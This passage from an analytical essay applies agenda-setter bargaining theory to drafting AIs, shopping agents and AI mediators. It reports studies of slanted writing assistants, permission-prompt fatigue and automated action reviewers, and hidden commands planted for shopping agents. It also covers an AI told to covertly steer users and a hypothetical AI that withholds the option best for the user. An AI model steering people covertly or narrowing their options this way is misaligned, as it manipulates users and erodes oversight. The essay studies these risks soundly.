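That is discouraging. Somebody who recognises a decoy can ignore it, but a writer who has been warned only that the suggestions are biased still has to think of the points the assistant left out. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might have to appear next to each biased suggestion to help. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is also unclear how long the shift lasts.

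A slant can also arise without anyone planning it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), had 118 people from India and the United States complete writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles. The result concerns how people wrote, not what they believed. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people can keep issues off an agenda without being aware of it, and a drafting AI can apparently narrow what people write in much the same way.

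Longer suggestions may also have more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studies predictive text that offers one word at a time, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions have a greater effect on the opinions people express. It also cites a finding that how alike essays become depends on how varied the model's suggestions are. If both results hold generally, a system that drafts whole plans should have more influence than one that completes words, and its influence should be greater if it keeps drafting the same plan than if it varies them.

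### The option and the argument

A suggested sentence in favour of standardised tests gives the writer text she can use and a reason to change her mind. Only the first has much to do with agenda control, which can work without persuasion. The superintendent, for example, got his 160 without persuading the mayor of anything. If slanted assistants worked only by supplying good arguments, their effect would be persuasion, like that of speeches and pamphlets.

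In their first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of receiving them as live suggestions. A third group read a list of the arguments and then wrote without an assistant. According to Dolan, the live suggestions changed opinions more than the list did, although the arguments were the same. So the information in the arguments can't account for the whole shift.

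The earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Jakesch and colleagues found that people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and by about the same amount throughout. If the assistant had gradually convinced people, their posts should have leaned further as they went on.

Psychologists have several explanations for how writing can change an opinion. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their stated opinion to match it. Or the assistant's points may be the ones that come to mind when they take the survey. Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to show which of these is right.

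*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and extend the ideas the AI proposes. This might explain why people who rejected every suggestion also moved. They had still spent time thinking about the assistant's points, which left them less time to come up with their own.

None of this isolates the effect of leaving an option out. The list and the live suggestions both gave only one side, but people saw them at different times and probably read them with different degrees of care. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same information and change only which ready-made options appear. In the email example, one group could see three replies that accept the job, while a second group sees two that accept and one that refuses. If more people in the second group turned the job down, argument would be an unlikely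 reason, since "Sorry, I can't" contains no argument for refusing. The writing experiments varied what the assistant said, and writers who disagreed could always type something else, so they are at best indirect evidence about the effect of leaving a refusal off the menu.

### What an approval rate can show

Some AI systems act as well as write. Anthropic's Claude Code is an *agent* that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so the user can veto each of a long series of small proposals.

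Users rarely reject what Claude Code proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93 per cent of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic published both figures while explaining why it wanted to replace the prompts with an automatic check.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading, because it depends on how good the requests are as well as on how carefully people read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which the user wouldn't want if she understood them. A careful user refuses those 30 and approves the other 97 per cent. A user who refuses 3 per cent at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only about one of the 30. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands.

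Anthropic commissioned a study to test how carefully people read permission prompts, with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

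This is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97 per cent figure. Still, the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. People protecting their own work may read more closely. The company also had an interest in finding that people review badly.

A user is captured by the proposer if she ends up far from what she would have chosen. This can happen even if she reads every prompt, since she may approve each step because it is better than stopping and never learn of a simpler approach that the agent didn't propose. A user who approves everything without reading isn't captured if the agent does what she wants. Researchers therefore can't detect capture from approvals alone, just as no one could tell from the mayor's acceptance of 160 that she wanted 100. They have to know what the user would have picked from a fuller set of options.

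Users treat plans quite differently from commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they evidently do object when the question is what to do rather than whether to run one more command. Refusing a plan also has little downside, because the user can explain what is wrong and ask for another. Her fallback is a revised plan, which is far better than the closed schools facing an Oregon voter.

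But neither a high refusal rate nor a high approval rate shows whether users get what they want. The refusal rate doesn't measure how much the next plan differed from the one they refused. Someone who rejects three plans and accepts the fourth has still chosen among four plans by the same drafter.

Many users had given up part of their veto. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

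In August 2026, the company made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges to be irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another approach or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again.

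Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands that the testers were given. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose the mode and may have used each for different kinds of work.

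Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier article. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of the 52 real cases it was tested on, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

On these figures, the automatic reviewer guards against harm better than a tired person does. But it is meant to stop only dangerous or unauthorised actions, so it passes harmless plans that the user would have disliked and could have vetoed.

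### AI agents as choosers

When an AI agent shops for somebody, the sellers and the shopping site propose the options and the agent chooses. In two experiments from 2025, the order of the offers strongly affected what agents chose, though it shouldn't matter to a careful chooser with settled preferences.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI assistants bought meals or hired contractors for invented customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. An assistant could search for businesses, write to them, receive proposals and pay for one. A purchase had value to the customer only if it included everything she had asked for, such as a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music.

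Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The models took the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely took the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time, without waiting for others.

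Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer, and three restaurants offer it for $14, $11 and $9. An assistant that takes the first acceptable offer pays $14 if the $14 restaurant answers first. Once that restaurant works this out, it can ask $19. Although three sellers are competing, the fastest one is in the same position as the superintendent.

Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, so the selection rates don't show how much customers lost. Another part of the study gives a better idea. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

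Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however long the list was. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes it more likely that a poor offer arrives first. The longer list left the customer worse off without any proposer having to plan it, whereas a longer menu in the Romer–Rosenthal model left the mayor no better or worse off.

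The simulated market also separates the effects of persuasion and order more clearly than the writing experiments do. In some runs, businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to the AI into their descriptions. A model that resists such tricks can still be easy to steer by proposing first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of them, but it was one of the two models that in some cases took the first proposal every time.

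The order of the search results mattered much less. Leading models picked each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever its place on the list. But Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that position had large effects in a different setting. Their agents saw a screenshot of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the positions at random 500 times for each of eight kinds of product, and also varied prices, ratings and labels, so they could estimate the effect of position separately from that of the product.

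If all eight products were identical and position didn't matter, each place would win 12.5 per cent of purchases. The researchers' estimates imply these shares instead:

| Model | Top left | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | top row, first column (37%) | bottom row, third column (4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | top row, second column (27%) | bottom row, first column (3%) |
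| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | top row, third column (20%) | bottom row, second column (6%) |

All three models favored products in the top row, but their column preferences differed. A site using position to promote a particular product would therefore need to know which model an agent used. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and position still had strong effects when they received the products as a ranked list of data without pictures.

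The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, and mostly avoided products marked as sponsored, but they sometimes missed small differences. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 overlooked it about 9 per cent of the time. Such mistakes were less common when the price difference was larger, so controlling the order of products gives a site the most influence when the products are similar.

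Sellers can adapt too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents. One rewrite significantly raised the product's share in a quarter of the trials, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

The two experiments don't really contradict each other about lists, because in one the agent could write to several businesses before it decided, while in the other it had to choose at once from a page. Either setup might be closer to how people's agents will shop. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and their biases can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

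### Groups that choose among AI drafts

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements for a group to consider. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each member of a small group first writes down an opinion on a political or social question. A language model then drafts several statements that the group might share. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots. The group receives the top-ranked drafts, and the members write criticisms, which the system uses to draft and rank new versions that go back to the group.

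Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 per cent of comparisons. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the discussion, participants' views had often moved closer together.

If a group prefers the AI's draft to a human mediator's, we learn which of the two proposers it would rather have, but not how close either came to the best statement the group could have agreed on. The simulated election can pick the strongest draft only from those the first model wrote. The members' criticisms work as a limited right to amend, since members can object to a passage but the machine writes its replacement.

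The bias ratings are also hard to interpret. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, most people called an assistant balanced that its designers had told to argue for one side. Tessler and colleagues offer more direct evidence from the texts. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

Convergence should be interpreted with the same caution. Suppose three members stand at 20, 50 and 80 on some issue, and each moves a fifth of the way towards whatever statement they all read.

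| | Members' positions afterwards | Distance between the extremes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 20, 50, 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Statement at 50 | 26, 50, 74 | 48 | 50 |
| Statement at 80 | 32, 56, 80 | 48 | 56 |

Members who read the same statement and move towards it end up equally close together whether the statement is a fair compromise or one member's own position. Only their average position differs, so anyone checking whether a mediator is steering a group has to measure that average as well as how far apart the members are.

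Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but raises a different objection, that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. If part of the value of deliberation comes from working out the wording together, a group can prefer the machine's statement and still lose something by not having written it. How much it loses is hard to tell from the experiments so far. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite the speculation about language models in deliberation, relatively few studies have tested how well they work.

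## How much of the proposer's power a drafting AI inherits

The experiments show that AI suggestions can change what people write and buy, but they don't measure how much power the AI has over a user who is free to refuse. The Romer–Rosenthal model can be used to work that out from only the proposer's ideal point *p*, the chooser's ideal point *m* and the fallback *q*.

For someone using a drafting AI, *m* is the reply or plan she would like best if she could see every possible one. Her fallback *q* is doing the work unaided, which includes the time and trouble as well as the result. We can think of the AI's *p* as the draft it would produce if she accepted everything. This requires only that its drafts tend towards some result, whether or not the AI wants anything.

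### Where the AI's target comes from

Training is one source of a drafting AI's influence over the options. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), a language model's own values silently shape its answers. When a model should be choosing at random, the paper's grading instructions count a pick as influenced if a stated preference drove it, such as the option seeming like the simple, classic choice. Praise for the option after the pick doesn't count.

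The company that deploys a model can also set *p* through its instructions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers told an AI agent to steer people among four options while appearing neutral. The agent would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer an option with a hidden incentive, 50 for either of two others, and none for the option that was best for the user. Commercial motives are usually less blatant. Martino Banchio, an economist writing for Bocconi University, asks whether a platform funded by advertising has an interest in showing people the best restaurant or the one that paid the most.

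Finally, *p* can differ from *m* by mistake. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that may misread the menu a person wants to choose from. The paper works out separately when the AI recommends only available options, when its recommendations match the person's preferences, and when they are consistent with one another. An AI could be consistent without matching the person's preferences if it always recommended what somebody else would like. Mistakes needn't benefit anyone, though, and if they fall on both sides of *m*, they don't push the user in any particular direction.

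### What the veto is worth

Suppose a teacher asks an AI to plan a 40-hour course. She wants 20 hours of practical work, but the AI's target is 32. If she planned the course herself, she would miss her ideal by 1 hour, and she dislikes the effort of planning as much as being another 2 hours off. Refusing the draft is therefore as bad for her as a plan that is 3 hours off, so she will accept any plan with 17 to 23 hours of practical work. An AI with this information would propose 23.

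Refusing leaves her worse off if she is short of time or hasn't planned a course for years. The table shows how many practical hours she ends up with for each of three possible targets.

| Her situation | Cost of planning unaided | Target 20 | Target 24 | Target 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice, with time to spare | 3 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| In practice, short of time | 8 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Out of practice, short of time | 14 | 20 | 24 | 32 |

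When the target is 20, *p* equals *m*. The AI then completely controls the menu but exercises no power against her, however badly she needs its draft. She gains most from the draft when she is out of practice, because it then saves her a cost of 14.

When the target is 32, she still never does worse than she would unaided. But this guarantee protects her less as her own planning gets worse, and in the last row the AI reaches its target.

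These figures assume that the AI drafts up to each teacher's limit. A simpler system might write the same 32-hour plan for everybody. The first two teachers would refuse it and plan for themselves, and the third would accept it. A worse fallback therefore helps both kinds of AI, but only the AI that drafts to each teacher's limit gains anything from a teacher who is in practice at planning.

An AI that aimed for the limit would have to know where that limit was. Banchio points out that an assistant must steer a conversation without fully knowing the user's preferences, which he considers a clear constraint on its power. He compares an assistant that always follows the same logic to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, so that some customers go along and the others ignore him. In a study with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit, he concludes that an assistant that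 doesn't fully know the user's preferences should vary its questions and recommendations at random.

Users often reveal their preferences to get useful drafts. Someone who writes "I need this tonight and I've never done one before" has told the AI that she has little to fall back on if she rejects its draft. That helps her if the AI is aiming for a draft close to the one she wants, and could hurt her if it isn't. This doesn't mean that any existing assistant uses such remarks against people.

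An employer can worsen the fallback without changing the AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes two ways for an organisation to use the same AI recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. If the teacher who is in practice dislikes writing a justification as much as she dislikes a plan 5 hours off, she will accept a plan up to 8 hours off instead of 3. An AI with a target of 32 can then get 28 hours instead of 23.

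### When using the AI makes refusing harder

The teacher's fallback may also depend on her past choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that people can lose control when their decision-making skills atrophy after prolonged use of AI. It argues that people can lose control even if no AI gains it, because what matters is what people can no longer do. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether such skills fade, or how quickly.

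Suppose that each term in which the teacher uses the AI's plan raises the burden of planning unaided by 1. She starts with a burden of 3 and accepts 23 hours of practical work. The next term she accepts 24, and after nine terms she accepts 32. Each plan was as good for her as anything she could have managed alone that term. But she ends up 12 hours from her ideal, while the burden of planning for herself would still be only 3 if she had kept in practice.

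In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations. This teacher's override rate is zero in both the first term and the last, so watching it would give no warning. The method would work better with an AI that always proposed 32. If its user gradually ran short of time, she would refuse every plan at first and none later, and the falling rate would be a sign that something had changed.

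### An offer with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game*, an AI paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), models a robot that can ask a human's permission before acting. The robot has one fixed action available. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to approve it or press the off switch. Its only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Announcing the action is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which the fallback, switching off, is worth zero.

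Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. On average, acting at once is then worth −2, switching off is worth 0, and asking is worth 6, because she will approve the action only if it is good for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. The size of the advantage is the smaller of two averages:

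- what the robot would lose by switching off when the action was good (here 0.6 × 10 = 6)
- what it would lose by acting when the action was bad (here 0.4 × 20 = 8).

The robot in the proof defers because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and trusts her to act on them. If it were certain what the action was worth, it would gain nothing by asking, and would lose if she made mistakes. A little uncertainty may not be enough to make it ask. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, so that acting at once is worth 8.5 on average. If the human gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is worth only 7.4, and a robot that cares about her will act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

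A designer could make a robot ask more readily by making it less sure of itself. But making it less sure than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a drafting AI always does.

The theorem shows when a robot will let a human refuse an action. It doesn't cover which action the robot will propose if its goals differ from hers, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume no inherent conflict between robot and human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which chance determines what the action is worth and only the human learns the result. The robot's objective is still the human's utility.

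Now suppose the robot has three possible actions and a target of its own:

| Action | Value to the human | Value for the robot's own target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | −5 | 12 |

A robot that shared her goals and knew these values would propose A. A robot with its own target would prefer C, but she would refuse it. If disabling the off switch reduced the robot's payoff by 3, doing C against her will would be worth only 9 to it. It does better to propose B, which she approves because it is worth 1 to her and the alternative is nothing.

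The off switch has protected her from C. But she has never been offered A, even though the robot has not interfered with the switch and she has had no reason to press it. An AI that reliably accepts refusals can therefore still have all the power of the superintendent, who also left voters free to vote no.

As with the mayor's 160, her approval doesn't show whether she would have preferred something else. A system that learned only from such approvals could become very good at avoiding refusals without learning what people like best.

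### When each side knows something different

Even an AI that fully shares the human's goals may do better to act without asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the shared goals but give each side information that the other lacks. In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files on a user's computer. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the AI knows whether the code is meant for the old system or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

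| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks, without telling her which kind of code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average with the old system, so she refuses, and 2 on average with the new one, so she agrees. The average result over the four cases is 1.

They do better if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. She then knows that any code it asks about is for the new system, so she can refuse it if she has the old system and approve it if she has the new one. The average rises to 1.75, the best they can achieve.

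Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, obvious remedies such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited message can backfire, because the best strategy sometimes then has the AI defer to her less.

In the file example, the AI acts as a gatekeeper, and the user benefits because it decides what to bring to her by the same standard she would use. If it used another standard, she might never hear about the matters on which they disagreed. The proofs don't rule this out, since they cover only a human and an AI with identical payoffs.

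They also assume that the human uses her veto sensibly, but people might one day hand the veto to an AI as well. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models represent three constituencies. One model makes a single final offer, all three vote, and the fallback takes effect if the offer fails. The researchers tell each model to maximise its own constituency's payoff, but they count its vote even if it goes against that interest. They also record every case in which the plan that passes leaves a constituency worse off than the fallback. Under majority rule, this can happen even if everyone votes correctly, as it did to the two voters who wanted the smallest school budgets. Under unanimity, it can happen only if a model approves a plan that harms its own constituency, so a delegated veto protects people only if the delegate can tell a bad offer from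 a good one.

### Choosing replies with a brain implant

For some people with paralysis, writing unaided is extremely slow. Synchron makes a *brain-computer interface*, a device that turns brain signals into commands for a computer. Doctors insert it through the jugular vein into a blood vessel on the surface of the brain's motor cortex, where it detects the user's intention to move and transmits that intention as a click.

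In July 2024, Synchron announced a chat feature that uses OpenAI's models to suggest messages based on context such as the user's emotion. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, said the AI offers predictions and the implant lets the person choose among them. A 64-year-old user named Mark said the feature saved him time and energy, NBC San Diego reported. *ChatGPT brain implant lets users control devices* reports that the feature draws on past conversations and that he can send a reply with a single click. He found that the suggestions were getting closer to what he would say, including the occasional swear word.

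Brad Smith has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and can't speak. He was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He described a similar system to Fox News in *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*. An app listens to the conversation and uses Grok 3, an AI model from another of Musk's companies, to suggest replies, which it can speak in a copy of his old voice. He says it isn't perfect but keeps him in the conversation. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* quotes him on authorship: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

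Information theory gives a rough idea of how much of such a reply the user supplies. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one reply from a menu of four conveys at most 2 bits, since two such questions are enough to single it out. If the user picks one reply 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, a pick conveys only about 1.4 bits on average.

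The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in the mid-twentieth century that English text carries roughly one bit per character, because earlier letters make the next one fairly easy to guess. A 75-character reply therefore holds very roughly 75 bits, and a user who picks it from four options supplies at most two of them, or less than 3 per cent. The user would need at least 38 such choices to specify the whole reply.

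So the AI supplies nearly all the wording. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the AI's share of the content, because a reply is more predictable to somebody who has heard the question and so contains fewer than 75 bits of information. Some of what the AI supplies also comes from the user. If it suggests a joke because Mark has made similar ones, the joke comes partly from him.

You can't tell from a count of bits whose interests the reply serves. A patient who agrees to an operation conveys at most one bit, but she may be making the most important decision of her life. If one of the four replies is exactly what Smith would have written, he loses nothing by picking it and saves a lot of time. Someone who writes every word can still be influenced by the assistant. In the experiments on slanted writing assistants, people's opinions shifted even when they had rejected every suggestion.

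In the setter model, the effect on the user depends instead on how far the suggestions are from what he would like to say and how good his alternative is. If Smith has to type a reply letter by letter while others are talking, the subject may have changed before he finishes. His veto would therefore protect him less than most people's if the AI's target were far from his ideal. Slow typing also makes the system more valuable to him if its suggestions are close to what he wants. Mark's comment that the suggestions were becoming more like him is some evidence of this, though it comes from one user of an early version.

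### Whether a veto amounts to control

Smith's remark about responsibility expresses one side of a wider disagreement. On this view, a person who can refuse a draft, ask for another or write her own remains in charge. Banchio worries about the power of AI assistants to steer users, but still says the final decision remains with the user.

The setter model provides a good argument that a drafting AI has less power than the proposer in the model. Unlike Oregon's voters, who could only accept or refuse, the user of a drafting AI can usually propose, amend and refuse as often as she likes. She can also tell the AI what to propose.

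Suppose that each time the teacher complains, the AI closes half the gap between its plan and her ideal of 20 hours, and that each complaint bothers her as much as moving the plan 1 hour further from her ideal. Three complaints bring the plan from 32 hours to 26, then 23, then 21.5. She stops there because a fourth would improve the plan by less than 1 hour. Her total loss is equivalent to 4.5 hours, 1.5 from the plan and 3 from complaining. If she had been out of practice and unable to ask for another plan, she would have accepted the 32-hour plan and lost 12.

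Letting others draft is also common. Ministers sign letters their staff wrote, and we don't normally say the staff govern. A drafting AI can also give people options they would not otherwise have had. Boudreaux, who has helped develop a formal theory of how AI erodes human agency, says his own agency has in many ways grown, because he can now build software and simulations that were once beyond him.

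The opposing view is that final approval over options somebody else chose is only formal control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) applies agenda power to AI directly. It identifies three ways people can lose the capacity to shape collective decisions: AI systems can replace people in the decision, gain a say of their own, or determine which alternatives reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls the last one the most subtle, because people don't know about the options the AI excluded. He thinks that if AI shaped all the options, humans would no longer be in charge.

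Moon and Boudreaux measure power with *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. On a five-member council that decides by majority, any three members form one. If an AI writes every option the council votes on, these coalitions are still entirely human, so counting who votes would miss the AI's influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that tests of AI systems also measure when AI shapes the alternatives that reach people.

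Other writers have made similar arguments about individual users. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's work doesn't by itself establish control over the action that follows. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that the person approving the work must also be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and really override the recommendation or pass it to somebody else. Otherwise, her approval may become a formality, and people may blame her for results that she couldn't meaningfully control. Smith accepts responsibility for his replies, which is reasonable for short messages that he can read before sending. That responsibility would be a heavier burden for a user who approved a plan too long to check.

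### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. A veto can give the user control in the sense of protection from anything worse than the fallback, but not in the sense of getting what she would have picked from all the possible options. Once the two sides agree on a meaning, the rest of the disagreement depends largely on facts about the particular user and system.

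One such fact is whether the user would notice that an option is missing. Anyone can see that three cheerful acceptances leave out "no". But the right to write her own plan doesn't help the teacher find a method she has never heard of, and she can't ask the AI for it by name. Here the critics seem to have the stronger argument, since every right the other side lists depends on the user having some idea of what she wants instead.

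Asking again helps the teacher only if it moves the draft towards what she wants. She did well because every complaint halved the gap. If the AI had rearranged the lectures and left the practical work at 32 hours, three new drafts would have gained her nothing. Claude Code's users often reject its plans, but that doesn't show whether the next plan is closer to what they want.

The two sides also disagree about the fallback. People who trust the veto tend to picture a user who could do the work herself. Boudreaux expects dependence to grow, until people may lack the skill to take decisions back even if they have the chance. Both could be right about different tasks. Someone who uses suggested replies for a few years is unlikely to forget how to refuse a favour, but a programmer who approves an agent's code for that long might struggle to write it without help. This is a guess based on how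 the tasks differ, and testing it would require long studies of the same people.

Existing tests of AI assistants only partly cover these questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores, among other things, whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user. It deducts 8 points for making the decision or pushing hard for one choice, 4 for subtle steering such as biased framing, and 2 for not saying that the decision is up to the user. An assistant could avoid the first and last of these deductions by offering very few options and reminding the user that the choice is theirs.

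The hardest disagreement is over *m* itself. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority often begins before anyone makes a final decision, when an AI system helps to define what the decision is about. In schools, hospitals and welfare agencies, for example, the system can turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. A person who thinks in those terms may sincerely want something she wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

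Suppose that after a year of the AI's plans, the teacher now prefers 26 hours of practical work. If the AI proposes 26, she gets what she wants, and under the setter model the AI exercises no power against her. Yet the plan is 6 hours above her old ideal of 20. She may have discovered that practical work teaches more than she had thought, or she may just have got used to seeing so much of it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) faces this problem when it classifies real conversations by whether they could lead users to take actions that don't express their "authentic values". Somebody has to decide whether the teacher's authentic ideal is 20 or 26. Asking her in advance, as one of the experiments on slanted assistants did, would at least show that her ideal had changed. To learn whether she had good reason to change it, researchers would also have to show her the arguments and plans the AI left out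 and ask whether she still preferred 26.

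## Rules that limit a proposer

The mayor and the teacher were both vulnerable because one party wrote every offer, refusing would have hurt them, and neither had committed in advance to what she would accept. A rule can change any of these conditions, but each change has a drawback.

### The right to amend

In 1989, David Baron and John Ferejohn compared closed and open rules in a model of a legislature that divides a fixed sum by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division. Under the closed rule, members vote on it at once. If they reject it, the sum loses some of its value and a new proposer is drawn at random. Under the open rule, a second randomly chosen member either sends the proposal to a vote or offers an amendment, which uses up another round.

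Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested the model on groups of five students, who divided $25 that shrank by 20 per cent each round. In theory, a member who refuses a closed-rule offer can expect a fifth of the remaining $20, or $4. The proposer can therefore buy two votes for $4 each, keep $17 and give the other two members nothing. Under the open rule, he has to pay his two partners $6 each, because either of them might get the chance to replace his proposal with her own. That leaves him $13 if the proposal survives. Half the time it doesn't, because the member randomly given that chance is one of the two who would get nothing.

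| | Closed rule, theory | Closed rule, students | Open rule, theory | Open rule, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer keeps | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Settled in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The open rule cut the proposer's share by a quarter and caused more delay, as the model predicts. It also spread the money more widely. In the last five of the 15 sums that each group divided, 65 per cent of closed-rule proposals gave two members almost nothing, compared with 4 per cent under the open rule.

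Proposers kept much less than the theory allows because members refused every first-round share below $4 and accepted almost every share of $5 or more, much as people do in the ultimatum game. In a second experiment with the closed rule, the groups divided 25 sums of money, and one extra player followed a script of increasingly greedy proposals. By the end, proposers were asking for about $12, so the students' results may understate what an experienced proposer can get.

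Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, argue that Baron and Ferejohn underestimated the delay. A member who would amend a proposal if she got the chance may still vote for it, because voting it down wastes another round. The proposer therefore needs to satisfy only a few of the members who might amend, and can buy the remaining votes cheaply. With 51 members who hardly mind waiting, the two rules lead to these divisions:

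| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 51% | 27% |
| Well-paid partners | none | 7 members, 5.4% each |
| Other partners | 25 members, 2% each | 18 members, 2% each |
| Members who get nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Average delay | none | about 6 rounds |

Half the members get nothing under either the open or the closed rule, so the right to amend does little for anyone outside the final majority. If each round of delay halves the sum's value, the open rule leaves everybody worse off on average, including the members who aren't proposing. These figures come from one family of equilibria, and Britz and Gersbach don't rule out others. They suggest letting a small, representative committee amend freely and then putting its decision to the whole legislature under a closed rule.

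Someone working alone with a drafting AI doesn't have to wait for 50 colleagues, so amending a proposal is much easier for her. But she still has to think of the amendment or get a counter-proposal from a rival adviser.

### A better fallback

When the mayor's fallback rose from 40 to 90, the most she would accept fell from 160 to 110. The teacher can improve her own fallback by keeping last year's plan. Suppose it has 18 hours of practical work, she still wants 20, and reusing it takes no effort. She will accept only 18 to 22 hours, so an AI with a target of 32 can get no more than 22, even if she is badly out of practice at planning.

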